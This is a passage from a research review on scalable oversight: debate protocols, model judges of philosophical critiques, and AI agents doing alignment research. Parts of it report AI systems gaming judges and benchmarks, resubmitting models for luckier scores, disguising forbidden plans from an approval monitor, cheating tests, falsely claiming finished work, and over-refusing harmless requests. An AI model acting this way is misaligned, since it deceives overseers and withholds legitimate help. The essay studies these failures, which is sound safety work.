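2. If the lemma is true, the test is always right when it says that a number is not prime.
3. The test says that RSA-2048 is not prime, so it has prime factors.

The dishonest debater chooses a number X and replies:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. So it has no prime factors.

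The honest debater knows from the test that line 1 or line 2 of the reply must be false. But a debater who could reliably say which line is false would be able to factor the number. The honest debater can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest argument. If the debate continues into the details of the reply, it ends with a claim that some small range contains no factor, and that claim is almost always true.

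Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof of the test is much easier than factoring. Failing to find a mistake would then be good evidence for the proof but poor evidence for the claims about factors. The arguments in the physics debates had no such visible difference. The researchers also point out that people have believed incorrect proofs for years, as happened with Kempe's.

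Honest arguments about physics could also be long. The ones the researchers diagrammed already had around 30 claims with less than half of the detail filled in. The largest disagreement about a claim at the end of a branch was over whether its probability was roughly 100% or 96%. Differences this small compound across claims. If a conclusion requires 17 independent claims and each is 96% likely, the chance that they are all true is 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%. If each is 99% likely, the chance is about 84%. A judge who sees only one of the claims would need to tell 96% from 99% or more, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too difficult.

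The claims in an obfuscated argument are not independent, which makes their individual probabilities even less informative. If exactly one of 17 claims is false and nobody knows which, each is about 94% likely to be true, but there is no chance that they all are. To account for this, the debate rules require debaters to give each claim's probability assuming the earlier claims are true. In the RSA example, the honest debater could give the first claim a probability of 50%, and the second a probability of 0% if the first is true. This lets the debater state a consistent position, but the judge still can't tell whether it is correct.

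The judge therefore sees much the same thing in both cases, a long, complicated argument. One debater says that a flaw is unlikely enough for us to trust the argument, and the other says that a flaw is too likely. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one, so a random spot check will rarely tell them apart.

Several readers proposed solutions. One suggested that the honest debater start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument is suspicious. Barnes replied that the reasons for suspicion may be hard to put into words. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy, without having an argument a layperson could follow. Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance and quote from each other's. Barnes agreed that this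 works, but only if the arguments are short enough to write out.

Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier. The experiments showed that human debaters could often produce arguments in ordinary language with flaws that judges could not locate. It is less clear how hard the flaws were to find, since the researchers had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts.

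### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the false step. A prover, Alice, argues for an answer, and an estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely her claims are. Slightly simplified, the debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice divides her argument into a few subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
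3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new topic, and they repeat the last two steps.
5. In the final round, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

In the middle rounds, Alice earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if the inconsistency goes the other way. In the last round, the judge's decision replaces Bob's new probabilities. The possible rewards grow each round. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if Bob's first estimate favours her answer.

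This helps against obfuscation because Bob can keep Alice from profiting from an error that neither of them can locate. Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob says that each claim is 90% likely. Alice picks one and says that his probability is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. It is also zero if she says that his probability is too high.

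Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. First, an honest Alice can guarantee herself a certain positive average reward, whatever Bob does, if she can answer all her own subclaims correctly and her argument is stable. If Bob lies at the beginning, either he returns to the truth at some point or the judge's decision exposes him in the last round. Because the rewards grow, Alice more than recovers her earlier losses. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to what her rate of correct answers would earn her, even if her argument is unstable and she obfuscates.

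Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice if she makes few subclaims at a time. The bound on his work grows roughly eightfold with each additional subclaim. But the proof does not show how to train him. It constructs his strategy using a procedure that nobody can run, because each step requires access to the truth. The result also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any particular one.

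An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with published studies of a drug. Suppose eight studies find that the drug works and four find that it does not. If two of the eight are wrong, the majority disappears. If any two of the eight are equally likely to be the wrong ones, each of the eight has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 1/0.25 = 4.

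An argument that needs all 17 of its claims is much less stable. Suppose exactly one claim is always false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has only a 1/17 chance of being false, but the conclusion is certainly false, so ρ is 17. If the argument goes two levels deep, an honest Alice can count on a reward of 1/ρ³, which is 1/64 for the drug studies and 1/4,913 for the 17 claims. A training process would have a much weaker signal to learn from in the second case.

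*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explained the protocol for a wider audience, and Barnes replied in the comments. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the paper's title "a bit misleading". In her view, the difficulty had always been accepting good arguments that look like obfuscated ones, because a judge can already avoid the bad ones by rejecting everything suspicious. She doubted that the protocol solved the examples from her own experiments, though she allowed that the honest debaters in them might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate, thought the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem.

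Barnes also observed that the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. A July 2026 revision of the paper lets errors grow by the factor ρ, so it no longer excludes such arguments outright, but the rewards in the 17-claim example show the drawback. The revision suggests that debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean and use prover–estimator debate for fuzzier ones. This would suit conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence, but an alignment argument that needs several uncertain assumptions to all be true would still be unstable.

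The revision also corrects an error in the main theorem of the earlier version. The definition of stability used conditional probabilities (how likely a subclaim is given the others) when it should have used the probability of each subclaim on its own. Three computer scientists found and fixed the error and are now coauthors of the paper. Because the definition and the proof were written in mathematics, other people could check whether the definition supported the proof.

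### Debates between language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models with prover–estimator debate. They used small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover hardly changed during training. In one sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and nearly all of the estimator's probabilities were close to 50%.

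This failure does not refute the theorem, as Guan and Hou say, because the models did not meet its conditions. The debates were also too shallow for much obfuscation, and the researchers did not measure it. But the failure matters for anyone who wants to use the protocol, because proving that a good estimator exists is little help if training does not produce one.

Simpler kinds of debate have worked better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training models to win debates made judges more accurate on reading-comprehension questions. Earlier attempts at such training had not shown this convincingly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. On problems in code, logic and mathematics, debate was better than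 consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. A very weak judge may be unable to use a good objection even when a debater raises it.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its real accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising. Adding a critic prevented the fall in accuracy. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy reached with the judge alone and the best reached with the correct answers.

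Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post of the same title, report that the critic pointed out specific mistakes but also wrote in capital letters and told the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. They had to limit the length of its visible output because, in early runs without a limit, it fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed. They acknowledge that such a limit might also stop the critic from explaining a subtle objection.

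Irving has said that the experiments since the original debate paper were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. He and his colleagues hope to build problem sets designed to elicit such arguments. Average accuracy could easily improve even if a rare kind of argument still fooled the judge every time.

### Questions with known answers

The physics questions had known answers, as did the reading, code and mathematics problems in the later experiments, so the researchers could tell who was arguing for the wrong side and whether the judge had chosen correctly. In a dispute about an alignment argument, nobody can say with confidence which side is wrong. Carlsmith thinks scheming is far more likely than Belrose and Pope do, but neither side is the dishonest debater, and there is no known answer against which to check a judge's decision.

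Judges' biases are also harder to correct without known answers. When a commenter asked what happens if people systematically misjudge certain claims, Irving agreed that this could make debate fail no matter how well the debaters play. He gave safety research as an example, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

In the physics experiments, the researchers also removed most disagreements about what the question meant. Because some problems were ambiguous, they appointed a "question-definer", who could tell the debaters how to read a problem but did not see the debate. This was sensible because they wanted to study debate and regarded arguments over definitions as mostly an artefact of their set-up. But in an alignment argument, the definition itself may be in dispute. Belrose, Pope and Hubinger disagreed about whether to count functions or parameter settings,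 so a question-definer could not have told them which to count.

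## How well models judge objections to philosophical and alignment arguments

People who disagree about a conclusion may still agree on whether an objection to it is any good. Cooper and colleagues built the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset on this idea. Each entry contains a position, a critique of that position, and experts' ratings of the critique but not of the position.

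Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object that our moral intuitions depend on more than consequences, and describe a case in which most people refuse to kill one person to save five. Or he could object that the theory breaks down when well-being is infinite. Someone with no opinion on utilitarianism can see that the first objection is more central and the second is harder to answer. They can also see that the second is nearly irrelevant if Alice was only discussing finite cases.

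Cooper and colleagues admit that this approach is hard to justify theoretically. Their evidence is that philosophers have settled few of their major debates, while people on both sides often agree on which arguments are important.

The first edition of the dataset, described in the 2025 paper, had 951 critiques of 442 positions. Most positions came from books, magazines, blogs, online forums and students' philosophy coursework, and language models wrote about half the critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings, by August 2026.

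### Centrality, strength and correctness

Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1. Four of them cover its clarity, its irrelevant content, whether it sticks to one issue, and its overall quality. The others are:

- Centrality: how much damage it would do to the position if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength: how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks.
- Correctness: what proportion of the critique is true.

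For example, an author might argue that X and Y would each lead to Z, that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, and that Z is therefore 75% likely. If X is false, the probability of Z falls from 75% to 50%, a reduction of one third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critic shows that X is certainly false, the critique's strength is 1. If the critic shows that X is half as likely as the author claimed, its strength is 0.5, and the probability of Z falls by one sixth, to 62.5%.

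In both cases, the critique should reduce a reader's confidence in the position by a fraction equal to its strength times its centrality. Correctness is separate, because a critique can be entirely true but address a point that hardly matters, or can refute the position and still include a false remark.

Cooper and colleagues compare raters on the product of centrality and strength because the two factors are often ambiguous. In their example, a critic argues that approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it violates an extremely important criterion. Suppose the critic is right about the violation, but the criterion is unimportant. One rater might think the target is the claim that approval voting is a good system, and give a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1. Another might think the target is the claim that approval voting satisfies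 the criterion, and give a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 1. They agree about how much damage the critique does, and both products are 0.1.

The product of centrality and strength also stays the same if a critic adds a bad objection to a good one. A critic who refutes a claim with a centrality of 0.6 gets a strength of 1, so the product is 0.6. If the critic also attacks the rest of the position and fails, centrality rises to 1 but strength falls to 0.6, and the product is still 0.6.

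### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers think that purely factual premises can never establish what someone morally ought to do. One of the positions in LMCA claims to refute this with a short argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. Its author says both premises are descriptive, since line 1 is about what someone believes and line 2 is about whether her beliefs are true.

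One critic objects that line 1 already contains an "ought". It does, but line 1 only reports a belief. A person who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations could accept it, just as a person could accept that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie owns a yacht without accepting that he owns one. Three experts gave this critique a centrality of 1, because the objection would be fatal if it were right, but they gave it strengths of 0, 0 and 0.1 and overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

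Another critic finds the "ought" in line 2. The conclusion follows only if line 2 means, among other things, that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it. This is a moral claim, even though line 2 contains no moral word. The same experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, gave the first critique an overall score of 0.9 and full marks for correctness. It wrote that line 1 "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content". Cooper and colleagues consider this one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, and fairly typical in that the model reached the wrong verdict without much thought. Techniques such as showing models examples first prevented some of these failures, but not all.

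Both critics correctly conclude that the argument fails to derive obligations from facts. They would get the same mark if they were graded only on whether the argument succeeds. Their ratings differ because only one critic identifies the premise that contains the moral claim.

It is less clear whether this flaw is a step error. The inference in lines 1 to 3 is valid. The false claim is the author's remark that both premises are descriptive, and because the remark is explicit, a strict reader could call it a step error. But to see that it is false, a reader has to work out what it means for all of someone's beliefs to be true when some of them are moral beliefs, which is much closer to examining a definition than to checking an inference.

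### How closely the experts agree

Cooper and colleagues compare two sets of ratings by taking a weighted average of the differences between them. The weights are 0.5 for the overall score, 0.2 for the product of strength and centrality, 0.1 each for correctness and clarity, and 0.05 each for the other two scores. On the first Aunt Dahlia critique, Claude Opus 4 differed from Emery Cooper, the main rater, by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness. The weighted average is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73.

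Typical differences are much smaller. The table compares three experts' ratings with Cooper's first ratings, and gives the difference for GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper, on the same critiques.

| Second rater | Critiques | Difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

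The researchers also ran a more careful test on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some, without seeing each other's ratings. They then met for seven to eight hours to discuss their differences, with instructions to change a rating only because of the arguments, not just because others disagreed. Each rater's average difference from the group's final average was between 0.081 and 0.127 before the discussion and between 0.058 and 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's average difference was 0.169.

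The agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final average presumably includes each rater's own scores, and people who talk for eight hours can persuade each other of a mistake. It is more impressive that raters who held opposite views about one critique's conclusion ended up largely agreeing on how strong the critique was. We would expect this if they were judging the objection rather than favoring their own side, but it is only one case.

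Most of the raters' large initial disagreements were about how to read the position or the critique, or how much detail a critic needs to provide. Three large disagreements remained at the end. One was over a critique of the position that lacking money does not reduce anyone's freedom, because only interference by other people can. The critic compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs at birth, and finds it implausible that only the second is unfree to walk. The raters' overall scores for this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing they found the comparison.

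In another case, a critic objects to a proposal to give every residential district the same ethnic proportions as the whole country, if necessary by moving people, on the grounds that people have a right to choose where they live. The overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have taken the objection into account. The same question arises in the dispute about counting schemers. Carlsmith had stated doubts about the strict counting argument before Belrose and Pope published theirs, so a rater would have to decide how much of their objection was already part of his position.

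The dataset also depends heavily on Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 edition. The total number of ratings implies that at least 766 critiques, more than half of the dataset, have no rating from anyone else. In the test on 52 critiques, her first ratings differed from the final average by 0.123, which fell to 0.077 after she rechecked most of them. A single rating by a careful expert is therefore noticeably noisy. While rechecking, she could see the best language models' ratings, which may have drawn hers towards theirs, although she felt that rereading the critiques helped far more.

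### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The 2025 paper also tested whether models could rank two critiques of the same position in the right order. A model that gets the order wrong loses the difference between Cooper's two ratings. For example, it loses 1 if it prefers the wrong Aunt Dahlia critique, but only 0.02 if it reverses two critiques that Cooper rated 0.45 and 0.43. GPT-5 lost 0.080 on average, compared with 0.173 for random ratings.

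Extended reasoning made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average loss from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess is that companies mainly train this kind of reasoning on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to verify, and that it does not carry over to conceptual questions. On competition proofs, however, longer reasoning clearly helped a model judge individual steps. The pattern may be changing. In a small evaluation reported in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a loss of 0.050 when it reasoned first and 0.065 when it answered immediately.

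The Conceptual Reasoning Index, published in August 2026, combines LMCA, weighted at 60%, with two other tests weighted at 20% each. Cooper explains that much AI safety work concerns systems more capable than any human, for which there is no obvious reference class. Researchers therefore have to rely on argument, and they want to know how well models can help.

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) measures whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent. Suppose a model gives a 20% probability that advanced AI systems will scheme, and another copy of it gives a 30% probability that they will scheme and their developers will not notice. At least one answer is wrong, because scheming can't be less likely than scheming that goes unnoticed. This check requires no knowledge of scheming, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong. The two copies may even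 have understood "scheme" differently, an equivocation we couldn't detect from either answer alone.

The dataset contains nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types. Models wrote them, and the index uses only the 567 that researchers checked and approved. A low score is a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning, but a high score doesn't show that its beliefs are true. Carlsmith's estimate of the probability of scheming and Belrose and Pope's much lower one could each belong to a consistent set of beliefs.

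Unlike the first two tests, the third, DTBench, has an answer key. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents, such as copies of it, will do. Random guessing gets 40% of them right, and Claude Fable 5 got 98%. Models therefore come closer to a perfect score on DTBench than on the other two tests, though this may be because its questions are easier.

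As of 10 August 2026, the highest score on the index was 73.6, by Claude Opus 5, with a 95% confidence interval of ±2.1. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible score is about 91. This comes from a ceiling of about 85 on LMCA and about 100 on each of the others, since 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Even if Claude Opus 5 had scored 100 on both of the other tests, it would have needed 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6. The best models' scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate in about a year. (They developed the index in collaboration with Anthropic, whose model leads it. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's GPT-5 did best.)

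Epoch AI describes the score on the LMCA part of the index as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A judge that rated every critique at exactly half the experts' rating would score 100, although it would never rate anything above 0.5. The score therefore mainly reflects whether a model can tell better critiques from worse ones, rather than how often it is right.

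The ceiling is about 85, a correlation of 0.85, because the experts' ratings are noisy. Even an ideal judge's ratings would account for only about 72% of the variation in the experts' ratings (0.85²). Cooper and colleagues estimated this ceiling from how much the experts disagree with one another, so, as with the graded competition proofs, it does not allow for errors the experts all share. The researchers also note that a different choice of raters might have given different results.

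### Worthless critiques with high scores

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to teach a model to rate critiques better. The researchers had Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. They used the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each, as its rating. They then trained the model to match the experts' ratings on part of LMCA and tested it on the rest.

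The researchers repeated this with five different divisions of the data. The trained model ranked critiques better than the untrained one every time, and training closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8.

Most of the improvement came from low-quality critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that the experts had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Author of the worthless critique | Critiques | Untrained model's average score | Scored 0.9 or higher by untrained model | Scored 0.9 or higher by trained model |
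|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model's percentages correspond to about 17 model-written critiques and 4 human-written ones. The model may have scored them this way partly because it mistakes fluent, confident writing for a good objection. Style can't be the whole explanation, because its average score for worthless human-written critiques was also high.

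The way the dataset was made also affects this comparison. Cooper and colleagues generated many model-written critiques for LMCA and had their best judge models rate them. They selected some critiques that the judges disagreed on and others that the judges rated highly, including some that did not deserve it. A bad critique that no judge liked was therefore less likely to be included. The judge study acknowledges this selection effect but calls it fairly weak, because nobody had chosen the critiques to fool Qwen in particular. Still, the 29% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often Qwen would overrate ordinary bad model-written critiques, and it may well be too high.

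Training improved the model's ranking of the critiques, so it did more than lower every score by the same amount. A more serious concern is that the model may have learned to recognise who wrote a critique. In LMCA, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong, so a judge could do well by recognising the author's style.

To test this, the researchers had the critiques rewritten, and the trained model kept its advantage. On Mandarin translations, it did worse than the untrained model in two of the five divisions, possibly because training stopped too early. In one division, the untrained model's average loss on the English critiques was 0.111. The original training reduced it to 0.076, and training for four times as many passes through the data reduced it to 0.053. On the Mandarin translations, the corresponding losses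 were 0.098, 0.084 and 0.055.

Memorised wording therefore can't explain most of the improvement, but the researchers acknowledge that some superficial features survive a rewrite. For instance, a model might tend to begin with a broad complaint and end with a list of neglected considerations, and a paraphrase would keep that structure. The researchers also expect a model trained to score well with such a judge to exploit its weaknesses, as happened in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment.

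### Which flaws the ratings reward

We cannot tell from LMCA's scores whether models are worse at judging objections to flaws outside an argument's steps, because none of the seven scores records whether the critic objected to a stated line, a definition, an analogy or an omission. Someone would have to label the critiques this way and compare the models' errors across the groups. The Aunt Dahlia example suggests that labellers would sometimes disagree.

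The rating instructions nevertheless affect how much credit each kind of objection can get. When a position is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. In the three-line argument about shutdown, a critic might say only that line 2 is false because a chess program does not resist being switched off. This objection would earn little credit because it does not affect the strong reading of "pursue goals". A critic who noticed the equivocation, set out both readings and answered each would score much higher.

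Objections to a position's framing score lower because raters have to read positions fairly literally. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a position that says only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another. The objection that the first system is more likely to elect extreme candidates gets a centrality of 0, because the position never says that system is better overall. By the same rule, if someone claims only that training method A is safer than training method B, the objection that neither is safe enough to use would also get 0. That score is fair to the author, who made no claim about using either method, but the objection may be the most important thing a reviewer could tell a developer who has to choose between them.

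Critics can get credit for pointing out an omission if they say what was omitted. For example, a critic who identifies a serious downside of a policy can get a high score, but one who says only that the policy might have other downsides should get a strength of 0, because anyone who proposes a policy already knows that.

Scale's *MoReBench* offers another way to check models' reasoning for omissions. It has 1,000 moral dilemmas, and 53 philosophy experts helped produce more than 23,000 criteria for judging models' reasoning about them. In one dilemma, students rely too heavily on an AI chess tutor, but reducing its help might put them at a disadvantage in an important tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro discussed the effect on learning but left the tournament out of its final reasoning. On average, models' reasoning satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful outcomes but only 47.9% of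 those about weighing considerations against each other. These criteria can expose an omission only if the experts thought of the missing consideration.

A model judging a critique in LMCA also has an easier task than a reviewer, because the critic has already proposed a fault. Researchers can also use the dataset to test the harder task, by having one model write a new critique of a position and a second model rate it after seeing the instructions and the existing critiques with their ratings. Cooper and colleagues say this produces fairly accurate ratings, but the index so far includes only how well models judge critiques.

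Alignment arguments may also account for only a small part of the scores. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, which announced an early release, only a small minority of the entries were about subjects such as AI safety and decision theory, though the team planned to add more. A model could therefore do well on LMCA mostly by judging objections in ethics and politics, and still be poor at judging an objection that depends on how SGD selects among networks.

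## What errors appear in alignment research produced by AI

The language models tested on LMCA only had to judge objections that someone else had written. AI systems now also carry out research from start to finish, and researchers have begun to record what goes wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from experimental work, some of it on alignment and some on AI in general.

### Two rejected papers

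In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, rented GPUs and $3,000 for model usage. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as a conference referee would, knowing that an AI had written it.

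One question, related to alignment, is whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits and control it by changing the model's parameters. This matters for safety because a model's personality affects, for instance, how likely it is to cheat during training. The other question, from AI research in general, is how to build a detector that, without access to the right answers, warns when a model that predicts from tables of data has become less accurate.

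The two reviewers rejected the agents' papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, so engineering was not the reason for the rejections. The table sorts some of the reviewers' objections by where a reader would have to look to find the fault.

| Objection | Paper | Location of the fault |
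|---|---|---|
| Concludes that no signal of a certain type works, after a few failed | Detector | Inference |
| The main text and the appendix describe different alarm rules | Detector | Stated premise |
| Presents a known method as a contribution | Detector | Stated premise |
| Tests mostly on artificial changes to the data | Detector | Framing |
| Measures a trait by counting typical words | Personality | Definition |
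| Studies five hand-picked traits | Personality | Framing |
| Lacks a comparison with ordinary training | Personality | Omission |

The reviewers did not use these categories, and another reader might classify an entry or two differently. The first three are step errors. In the clearest one, the agent tried several signals from inside the prediction model, found that none beat methods that ignore the model's insides, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He could point to the faulty claim, and the agent could have fixed it by saying only that the signals it tried did not help.

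Fixing the personality paper requires choosing a better measure and running the experiment again, not just rewording a sentence. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait by the share of each model's words that appeared on a list of words typical of that trait. A model that had merely learned to write "delighted" more often would count as more cheerful. The reported percentages could therefore all be correct and still be weak evidence about personality.

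The agents had plenty of warning about these faults. Each could request a review from a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer called the five traits the "friendliest possible case" and objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not establish a general conclusion. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which can fix an inference that goes too far but not a bad measure or a missing comparison.

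It is unclear how good these AI reviewers were. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. When Kirgis and colleagues gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes, although it did find a dataset with real changes in it. The study also covers only two questions, and the human reviewers had already answered them in their own way. The main team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which might have affected how they interpreted the failures. The agents had to submit a paper and could not instead report that they had nothing worth publishing.

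### Ten failures with benchmarks

AI agents did much better on alignment problems that already had a numerical score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, to work on ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The agents invented ways to retrain small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt took about half an hour on one GPU, and the agents could try another method after seeing the score.

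Each method was scored by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model behaved well in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the method had closed half of the gap to 100%. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another scored zero.

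For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always did better than no training when another AI system questioned the model over several turns. They also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven problems the researchers had tried. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

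Benchmarks and monitoring models judged this work, instead of referees, so there is no list of objections to classify. But the study's own checks show some ways in which such research can mislead:

- One team tried to stop models from obeying instructions hidden in the data they process, and saw its score on only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, which means that it made the model worse on one of them.
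- Teams working on jailbreaks with a single benchmark could score well by making the model refuse more. Some of the resulting models also refused most harmless requests, and only a separate check for this ruled them out.
- The main runs included a check that training had not damaged a model's general abilities. At the sample sizes used, it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods passed, but all ten made the model worse at following detailed instructions, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points.

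In each case the measurements can be accurate, and the error is in how someone interprets them. A developer who reads "passed the capability check" as "lost no capability" is making an unstated assumption. Chen and colleagues say that the check only rules out a collapse in capability. This is not the agents' error, because people designed the check, but anyone who uses the agents' methods inherits it.

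The agents also cheated at times. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. The resulting score is real but misleading, because the other attempts are left out. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved an agent trying to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that approved its code. Some cases fell into more than one group. None of the reported winners came from cheating. However, Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each flagged case, so it was judging another copy of itself, and the 2.4% excludes anything the monitor missed.

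### Work that is reported as finished

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that, in his experience, AI systems oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He sees this mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results a program can't easily check. This is one person's account of AI work in general, and it doesn't measure how often these problems occur. Bowkis and colleagues cite related figures from the models' developers, who reported that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples.

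A false statement in the system's summary that the work is finished is a step error, but a reader can discover it only by opening the files and seeing what is missing. A problem that the system leaves out of its summary is an omission, and the reader doesn't even have a sentence to check against the files.

Kirgis and colleagues found less of this. In five cases, helper agents invented or misrepresented results, but the main agent, which was instructed to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. The finished papers reported negative results and discussed their limitations at length. The instruction to double-check may explain part of the difference from Greenblatt's experience, though nobody has run the same tasks with and without it.

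METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also concerns AI agents in general. METR, which evaluates AI systems, assessed the risk of misalignment in agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Its evidence included benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR notes that on one benchmark, agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks. We can check the result by running both programs on the same inputs and comparing what they do, so it is little evidence of whether the same agents would have chosen a better measure of cheerfulness.

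### Ten papers with one assumption

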